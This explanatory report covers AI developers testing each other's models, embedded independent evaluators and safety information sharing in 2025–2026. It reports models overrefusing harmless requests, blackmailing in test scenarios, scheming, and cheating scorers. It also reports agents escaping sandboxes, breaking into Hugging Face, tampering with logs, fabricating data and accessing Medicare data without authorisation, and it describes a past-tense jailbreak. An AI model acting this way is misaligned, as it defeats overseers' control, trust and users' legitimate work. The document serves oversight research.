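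Anthropic found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned". In most tests, o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. When given standing instructions that encouraged it, they offered detailed help with making drugs and bombs and planning terrorist attacks, often after one direct request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users even when they seem delusional. But o3 was the most likely to refuse harmless requests, refusing them in about 4% of some extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

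Anthropic also used fictional scenarios designed to elicit blackmail. In these, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two models, so their figures can't be compared with other models' figures.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. The Claude models were good at obeying a deployer's rules when a user tried to override them, and both matched o3's perfect score at keeping a password secret. They scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each, and the Claude models were most vulnerable when a harmful request was rephrased as a question about the past. After reading many of the transcripts, however, OpenAI's staff attributed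 most of the gap in jailbreak scores to the automatic grader, which often marked a tactful refusal as a failure.

On factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, so they rarely stated falsehoods. In one of these tests, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made up more. OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios 100 times each to look for scheming, such as claiming to have finished an impossible programming task. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, Opus 4 and o4-mini schemed more, and the two companies' models showed almost no difference overall.

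Both companies warned against reading the results as a ranking. They had built the scenarios to be difficult, so the percentages don't estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Each company also knew its own models better. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-only set-up designed for Claude, which almost certainly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using software tools in about 6% of all transcripts. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller models, and some of its other prompts had already worked on particular OpenAI models. Such tests can miss weaknesses that only Claude has.

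OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and wanted more standardisation to make the next round easier. But Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to use would often achieve more.

All six models are now out of date. When the reports came out, OpenAI had already released GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1. The figures therefore don't measure the models on sale today. Testing after release also has a practical weakness. If developers replace their models every few weeks, a test that takes two or three months from start to publication covers models that customers have already stopped using or soon will.

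*Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) recounts that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API on 1 August, after the tests but before the reports. Anthropic had found OpenAI's engineers using Claude Code, its programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5, and its terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. That exception is hard to police because a developer that tests a rival's model for safety also learns what performance its own product has to beat.

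### Two plans for 2026

On 14 September 2026, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, Musk proposed cross-testing on a much larger scale. ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) lists the companies he wants to include: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" of the leading Chinese developers. Each company would run its own tests on all the others' models.

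Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026) describes a plan in which developers would give their rivals API access to a model before launch. The rivals would look for dangers such as deliberate deception and help with biological or nuclear weapons. They could warn the public if the developer left a fault unfixed, but they could not stop the launch. Musk expects the threat of lawsuits or criminal charges to make a developer hesitate to ignore a warning.

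If eight or nine companies tested one another's models, each new model would face seven or eight different sets of tests. A developer could train its model to pass one known set, but doing the same for seven or eight sets written by competitors would be much harder. The drawback is the amount of work. Eight companies would need 56 testing arrangements and nine would need 72, counting each direction separately. Every tester would have to adapt its tools to unfamiliar models or repeat the errors that Anthropic's text-only set-up caused in 2025. Testers would also have to finish in the short time before a launch.

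When La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* appeared, no rival had accepted Musk's proposal that large AI companies test one another's models. Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față* reports that Musk thought China would probably agree and that the testing could start quickly. Access should not be much of an obstacle, because engineers in Beijing and San Francisco can query one another's models remotely. It is unclear whether their governments would let them test unreleased models.

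A week later the press reported a more modest plan. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding contract to test each other's models for vulnerabilities and dangers, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models but not unreleased ones, and neither would keep the other's data. The press summaries don't mention relaxed filters or a duty to publish, so the contract, though enforceable, may have offered less than the 2025 exercise.

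It is unclear whether the talks collapsed. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described them on 22 September as still in progress. Two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote on an investment site that the deal had fallen through after reaching the contract stage. Ehsan cites only a summary on The AI Daily Brief, a podcast, that the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons". The original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, places the idea in "the recent past", before the year's run of cybersecurity incidents. That wording suggests the talks had at least stalled, but does not establish that either company walked away.

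### Are rivals good inspectors?

Rivals know how to build difficult tests. Bowman and colleagues point out that designing a scenario involves too many choices for any single team to explore, and that much of this work never leaves the company that did it. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic's tests covered areas that OpenAI did not prioritise itself, such as whether a model will report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. But OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. The exercise is therefore better evidence that rivals can confirm known faults than that they discover unknown ones. Confirmation still has some value, because outsiders have less reason to doubt a fault or a clean result when a competitor reports it.

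Rivals also have more reason than a company's own employees to look hard for serious faults, because finding one may delay a competitor's launch rather than their own. The same motive makes a rival's warnings hard to trust. When a new generation of models arrives every few weeks, a warning that delays a competitor by two weeks benefits the rival even if it later proves false.

Neither company seems to have exaggerated the other's faults in 2025. Anthropic rated o3 at least as highly as its own models, and OpenAI ranked Claude first at following a deployer's instructions. But they had little to gain from exaggerating, since the models were already on sale and no launch could be delayed. They also exchanged results before publishing, to avoid misunderstandings. Musk's plan would depend much more on the testers' honesty. A voluntary body could help by requiring anyone who raises an alarm to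 hand over the prompts and answers, so that a third party can repeat the test. Any promise not to keep data would then need an exception, or the tester would have nothing to hand over.

Two rivals that each hold an embarrassing finding about the other may also prefer to publish neither. Agreeing on a publication date before the tests begin makes this harder, and so does a larger group. If seven testers examined the same model, all of them would have to keep quiet, and any of them could gain by speaking. Ehsan sees a risk that, with only two testers, dominant laboratories will certify each other and raise barriers to smaller competitors without making their models much safer. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, expects that the contract could draw attention from competition regulators. Nuclear plant operators also inspect one another, but they have less to gain when another operator is in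 trouble.

The worry about trade secrets deserves more weight at some levels of access than at others. Ehsan argues that a tester learns the model's capabilities and failures, which harms the developer immediately, while the safety benefit is spread thinly over everybody. This is a strong objection to testing before release, but a weaker one to the contract that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed, because any customer can already query a commercial model and collect its answers for distillation. The promise not to keep data would reduce the risk a little further, although engineers would still remember what they had seen.

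Legal liability may be a bigger obstacle to cross-testing than espionage. If a developer launches a model after a rival has warned it in writing, the warning is evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Musk counts on this to make warnings effective, but, as Ehsan observes, a company that stays out of the scheme never receives such a warning. The legal risk that would give companies a reason to heed warnings therefore also gives them a reason not to join. That reason would be weaker if a court could treat refusing to join as negligent in itself, or if customers insisted on models that rivals had tested.

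Even honest and capable rivals would miss what happens inside a company before it releases a model. Mint reports that OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) used an exposed access key to fetch data during training, and invented the data when that failed. Another uploaded files to the internet without permission so that it could cite them in an answer. A competitor querying the finished product might never see such behaviour, though someone with access to the training records could have.

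### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, urged voluntary slowdowns a few days before Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Pachocki wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce shared safety thresholds, according to *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* (Mitchell, 2026). He did not include rival developers, and cross-testing would not help them much to enforce the thresholds anyway.

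A tester who gets one harmful answer from a model has proved the fault exists, and others with the same access can try the same prompt. To verify a slowdown, however, an inspector has to establish that no forbidden training run is happening. Finding none in one data centre does not rule out a run in another, or on chips the developer rents abroad.

Rivals can learn little from a developer's released models about whether it has slowed down. Suppose a developer that normally launches every two months launches nothing for six. It may have slowed down, or it may be working at full speed and saving up the results, like the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model that secretly break a pacing arrangement. Rivals testing its released models would find no difference between the two cases until the next launch.

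Visiting a data centre is of limited help to an inspector, because the same chips can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run safety tests. If a developer with 100,000 chips has promised to use at most 30,000 for training, an inspector who sees all 100,000 busy cannot tell whether it is keeping the promise. The inspector needs records of what each chip was doing, and the developer writes those records.

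Even accurate records might not show whether a developer has slowed down. If better methods let it reach the same result with half the computing, it can halve the chips it uses for training without slowing down. Altman has said that pacing the frontier does not mean stopping, according to La Tercera. An inspector would therefore have to measure the speed of progress, which is harder than checking that a machine is off. Developers have not agreed on a way to do that. Rai reports that on 21 September OpenAI called for international standards to measure progress towards AI systems that improve themselves, including how much AI research those systems carry out on their own.

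Mistakes in inspections could also decide which company leads. Musk considers the models of OpenAI and Anthropic very close in capability, according to Infobae, so a few weeks of hidden progress could be enough. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) notes that American laboratories also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Chinese and American companies could test each other's models over the internet, but to check each other's computing they would have to admit foreign competitors to buildings that both governments regard as strategic.

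A narrower promise would be easier to check. For example, developers could agree not to start a training run above a certain size before a certain date, and list every data centre they use. Inspectors could then compare the job records with electricity bills and chip purchases, since it is harder to falsify all three consistently. But they would also learn how much computing power the developer has and what it plans to do next, which is a lot to reveal to a competitor. Amodei's proposal relies on embedded evaluators instead of rivals.

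## Can independent evaluators do the inspecting instead?

An evaluator that sells no AI models has little use for a developer's training methods and gains nothing when a launch is delayed. A developer can therefore show the evaluator records that it would never show a competitor. The evaluator can also examine several rival developers on the same terms and tell all of them what it found.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, inspected OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains the procedure. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI inside the company. METR wrote each company a private report, got the company's approval before disclosing any confidential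 facts, and then published one report on all four. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies could start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without permission in pursuit of their own goals. None of the companies could have learned this about the others by testing their public chatbots. METR designed the exercise to run periodically instead of before launches, so companies don't have to delay products for it.

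The drawback is that one small organisation then holds the secrets of four competitors. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that developers worry evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

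### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator with nothing to sell can still depend on the company it assesses, most obviously for money. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators. According to the letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment or reward should depend on the evaluator's findings.

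A developer can influence an evaluator through more than money. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can choose a lenient one, which gives evaluators who want the next contract a reason to be lenient. A developer can also limit what the evaluator sees. When a manager refuses to hand over a document, the evaluator needs to be able to appeal to someone more senior and to say publicly that it never got the document. If the developer can delete findings before publication, readers cannot tell whether the evaluator found no problems or the developer removed them.

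Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which they disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) gives the example of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five for its Astra model, but SecureBio got four, so it tested less than it had planned. The disclosure didn't get SecureBio more time, but it helps readers judge how much weight to put on the result.

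### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to contain them. The agents escaped and got into a cluster of OpenAI's own computers, where they obtained secret keys, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The hacking had gone on for two months without anyone realising what the agents were doing.

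OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, examine its internal records of the attack. They had two days on site at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). METR took no payment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they note.

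Greenblatt (2026) summarised the findings in a shorter post under the same title. About 1,200 agents used a message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours they had found a cheat that worked throughout the hacking test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting such cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the board carried more than 70,000 messages.

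The public learned a good deal from METR's six days of access. OpenAI published its own 38-page account at the same time, but The Indian Express called METR's 91-page report the most comprehensive version yet, with new details of how the agents coordinated and tried to keep their plans secret.

There was also much the investigators could not check. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack. Wijk and colleagues give a longer period, 26 June to 13 July, which still leaves out most of the two months.

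The three people had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt complained that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Wijk found them "very credulous", often swayed by the reasoning of the rogue agents they were studying. The analysis agents ran on models similar to the ones involved in the attack. An investigator who relies on such agents may repeat a culprit's excuses as findings.

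A month before the report came out, METR described what a full investigation of such an incident should establish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of the questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR thought the investigation could take weeks or months.

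Evaluators can spend more time inside a company without the public learning more. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher at OpenAI testing the system that monitors its agents. The researchers could study internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, though OpenAI had them accompanied and kept their devices on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two non-profits had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and CNA reports that they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told the non-profits it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the patches.

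### The September pledges and what followed

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that access comparable to an employee's should let evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions behind it, speak to staff and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments.

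On 18 September, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first choice. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations directly. NPR points out that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. That appears to break one of the conditions in the researchers' letter, which came out the same day. But Accenture has far more staff than the non-profits, and it plans to evaluate other developers too, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

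On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a stronger arrangement, under which a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and in early talks with Hugging Face. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has itself disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

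On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out their tasks and the rules for their work. The table compares the main arrangements at both companies.

| Evaluator and developer | Access | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | comparable to an employee's | no settled rules |
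| METR at Anthropic | employee-like | its risk assessments |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | six people for four months; selected models, training data and staff | two reports, after redaction |
| METR at OpenAI | records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | findings, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks from early December; a handful of models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | one report, after redaction, with nothing on internal-only models |
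| Goodfire at OpenAI | "deep access" to models and systems | some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves each member of the Transluce team and decides on every request for more access. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

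Transluce did get some useful protections. It takes no payment for the pilot, and it can appeal a refusal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

### Whether employees can talk

An evaluator with limited time needs employees to tell it where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to interview staff, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors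 can ask to speak to other employees.

Employees had a recent reason to be cautious. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally and without details, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

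OpenAI denied that it had fired anyone for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's statement that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their public letter described. OpenAI did not specify the breach, and neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide who is right.

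The firings can discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so the easiest solution is to avoid evaluators. Written rules would help if a developer and its evaluators agree before the work starts on what staff may discuss and who decides in doubtful cases.

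### How little a test predicts

Even evaluators who can read every document and interview anyone they choose have to rely on tests that do not predict much. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean anything outside the settings in which researchers tested the model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, expects accuracy to fall further when evaluators test groups of agents, like the one at Hugging Face, instead of single models, because more things can vary.

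Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. A good score could show only that a model behaves well when it believes it is being tested. This is one of the stronger arguments for embedding evaluators, since they can study how a model behaved in training and in everyday use by the developer's staff, when it had less reason to suspect a test.

Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, still counts evaluations among the best evidence the industry has. Mallen sees fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task, they aren't doing it to further a long-term goal. Such findings can be grounds for more or less concern about a model, but not for certifying it as safe.

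### Fixing the incentives

The most familiar problem, which accountants share, is that the assessed company pays the evaluator. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC (2026) whether an auditor would lose its business after an unfavourable report. Anthropic itself thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. With pooled funding, all developers would pay into a common fund that paid evaluators regardless of their findings, so no developer could punish a critical report by cancelling a fee. Developers could still jointly cut the fund, so it should probably commit money for several years at a time.

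Donations are another solution. In August, METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and more money will not quickly increase the number of people who know how to examine a frontier model. Apollo needs six people for four months to study one kind of misbehaviour at one developer. Similar teams at five developers would require 30 people.

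Accreditation would let someone other than the developer judge whether an evaluator is competent and free of conflicts of interest. Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposes that governments license "independent verification organisations". Its head, Andrew Freedman, fears that evaluators who depend on large laboratories for revenue will otherwise start rubber-stamping. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, includes the idea. In September California's governor signed two laws on such organisations, one of which creates a register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. A voluntary body could also accredit evaluators, but its members would be licensing their own inspectors. Strict criteria would also reduce the already small number of evaluators at first.

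A licence does not entitle an evaluator to inspect a company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. He wants the law to require evaluations and set their extent. The European Union's AI Act only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators.

Publication rights are easy to grant, and they help even when the developer refuses access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell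 readers about the refusal.

The ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models is more serious. An embedded evaluator can prevent the secret progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model only if its report reaches the rival, and OpenAI's competitors will not see what the Safety and Security Committee sees. They wouldn't need the details, though, if the evaluator could state publicly whether the developer had done the safety work it promised on its unreleased models.

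A developer can still withdraw access whenever it likes, or let a pilot expire. A voluntary body could make continuous access a condition of membership and require evaluators to announce any loss of access the day it happens. This wouldn't stop a developer that wanted to race from cutting off its evaluators, but its rivals would know immediately instead of finding out at the next launch.

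## Which safety discoveries and incidents will rivals share?

A few evaluators can't find everything, so most of what we know about the dangers of a frontier model still comes from the company that built it. That company's reasons for warning its competitors, or not, depend on what it has found. It loses little by sharing a better testing method, but it could be sued if it reports that one of its own agents broke into a government website.

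The right audience for a finding also varies. A company can publish it, share it with a closed group, or give it to a neutral intermediary that removes names before passing it on.

| Information | Who gains | What the sharer loses | Most suitable channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | every developer, including those outside any industry body | the cost of the research, and sometimes a commercial edge | publication, for most methods |
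| Vulnerabilities and attack patterns | rivals with the same weakness, and their users | the chance to look safer than its rivals | members first, publication after repairs |
| Evidence of dangerous capabilities | rivals close to building a similar model, and governments | secrecy about what its next product can do | an intermediary, or members who receive only the test |
| Its own incidents | victims, and rivals whose systems could do the same | reputation, and possibly a court case | government for serious cases, an intermediary for near misses |

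### Safety methods

Publication reaches the most developers, and companies have little reason to avoid it for many safety methods. A competitor might learn how a company assesses risks, organises red teaming (having people attack its own model to find faults), works with auditors, vets new staff, or divides up permissions so that no single employee can release a model. Knowing these things would not help the competitor much in building a better model.

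Capability tests, security measures and alignment techniques (methods for making a model do what its developers intend) are riskier to share. A test can alert a rival to a dangerous ability that is also worth money. A detailed account of a company's security helps thieves as well as other developers. Alignment techniques often make a model more useful. For example, training on human ratings, which researchers developed partly for safety, helped produce chatbots that people would pay for.

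Companies can exchange such methods privately, as cybersecurity firms do when they publish general advice and share the details only in closed groups. But if the methods also improve the product, the group pulls further ahead of everyone else, and complaints like Aidan Gomez's about a "cartel" become more plausible. In the worked example of a race, sharing a safeguard could tempt careful developers to rush. Sharing a way to do careful work faster removed that temptation, so faster tests are a good thing to share first.

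In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026, were listed first. A person or another model can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it plans to cheat, but the paper warned that developers could easily lose this ability, for example by training a model until its reasoning looks harmless while its behaviour stays the same. It recommended that developers measure how well monitors can read a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

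Some developers acted on the idea. OpenAI published a set of tests for this in December 2025, and in early 2026 four developers let METR read their models' unedited reasoning. Yet by autumn 2026 Korbak was warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor what agents think. The companies gave up almost nothing by publishing the idea, but following it could mean giving up a faster or cheaper design whose reasoning nobody can read. A developer that did this alone would fall behind.

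### Vulnerabilities and attack patterns

A jailbreak can be as simple as asking about the past, which worked on the Claude models in 2025. A company that discovers one in its own model can expect it to work on some competitors' models, since developers train their models in similar ways. Publishing it immediately would let attackers use it on any vulnerable model, but staying silent would leave rivals' users exposed to anyone else who finds it. A private warning gives other developers time to fix their models before the public learns of the jailbreak.

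Rivals have a common interest in warning each other about attacks, because an attacker who fails against one model can try the next. A company that warns its rivals gives up a temporary advantage but can expect warnings in return. A private warning is less useful to a developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can fix its next version but not the copies people already have.

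### Evidence of dangerous capabilities

If a developer found that its new model could help an untrained person make a pathogen, rivals a few weeks behind would benefit from knowing this before they release their own models. But they would also learn what is possible and roughly how far ahead the developer is, which can make a close race more dangerous. A detailed account could also help someone make the pathogen.

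Rivals need the test more than the details. The developer could share its questions and the score at which it became worried without revealing its training methods. An intermediary can reveal even less by combining results from several companies. METR did something like this when it concluded that models at all four developers it inspected could start a small rogue deployment. The finding shows each company that its competitors have the same problem, without ranking them.

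Governments also need this evidence, but they may not notice it even when it is published. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the hacking skills of that year's models should have surprised nobody (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He pointed out that an AI agent had found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a common database program, as early as 2024. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley used leading models to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and Google's agent found about 20. All of this was public, but few policymakers had followed the trend.

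Many frontier developers already brief the US government voluntarily, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Meserole wants the government to clarify when it might have to make this information public. A company has a reason to leave out the worst parts if it can't be sure its briefing will stay confidential.

### How the Forum's agreement works

The best-known closed channel for vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Its staff spent about a year working out with members' experts and lawyers what the companies could exchange. All the members then signed an agreement in March 2025, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains. The six companies now using it are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers three kinds of information:

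- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into frontier models or manipulate them, and information about who is behind the attempts;
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help with biological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

The Forum has not published the full agreement, but its announcements outline how members share information. Suppose a safety team at Microsoft discovers a new jailbreak. The agreement is voluntary, so the team decides whether to share the discovery. If it fits one of the three categories, the team can send it through the Forum's confidential system, which has rules to protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within competition law. Staff who work on jailbreak defences at the other companies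 can then test and repair their own models.

The recipients may use the discovery only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, safety tests, threat detection and safety research. They may also use it to train a model, but only to close known safety gaps. These limits are a sensible answer to the worry that safety findings speed up capabilities, but they would be hard to enforce because an engineer who has learned from a rival's report why a model fails can't forget it when working on the next product.

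The agreement doesn't cover AI problems outside its three categories, and when it began, only members could take part. It has no separate category for a company's own accidents. The "threats" category covers only attacks on models, so a member whose agent broke into someone else's computers could report the break-in only as a vulnerability or a dangerous capability.

An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum will enforce the agreement. The comment says private channels are still valuable because a company's lawyers and press officers may let rivals read sensitive research that they would never let the company publish.

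### What members have shared

There is little public evidence of what has passed through the channel. The earliest documented examples are briefings on work that members were publishing anyway. The Forum helped notify researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks Anthropic had described and OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. Some tools were too sensitive to publish, so members were considering sharing them privately with other organisations. In May,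 the Forum said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" across its members.

These claims may well be true, but outsiders cannot check them because the Forum has not published how many reports members sent, which companies sent them, how quickly the others acted or what any particular repair achieved. Even a yearly count of reports and repairs in each category, with no company names, would show whether members use the channel often or rarely, without helping attackers.

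The most specific account, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models through distillation, against their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

One argument for this cooperation is safety, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. Another is commercial, since US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The cooperation is therefore weak evidence that rivals will share a discovery when sharing it brings them no income. Even with this incentive, the companies limited what they exchanged because they weren't sure what competition law allowed. Two months later, Meserole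 was still asking the government for guidance on competition law and export controls.

### A company's own incidents

Incidents are the hardest to share, because the company has to admit that something went wrong. But the details could be very useful to its competitors. If one developer's agent breaks into a website to finish a task, other developers can search their own records for similar behaviour and change their tests.

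On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). The model did not obtain sensitive personal data.

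Twelve weeks passed between the breach and the notice. OpenAI took at least six of those weeks to learn what its model had done, then between ten days and almost six weeks to tell the Australian government. With a three-day reporting deadline, Australia would have heard at least a week earlier, but still more than six weeks after the breach. A reporting rule therefore solves only part of the problem, because developers also have to watch their agents closely enough to notice an incident.

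OpenAI also sent the notice to a government agency's general email address, and it took several more days to reach the national cyber security centre, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report that draws on the BBC. Sam Altman conceded to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that OpenAI had problems with its protocols. A voluntary body could cheaply prevent this kind of delay by keeping an up-to-date list of contacts in each country and at each company.

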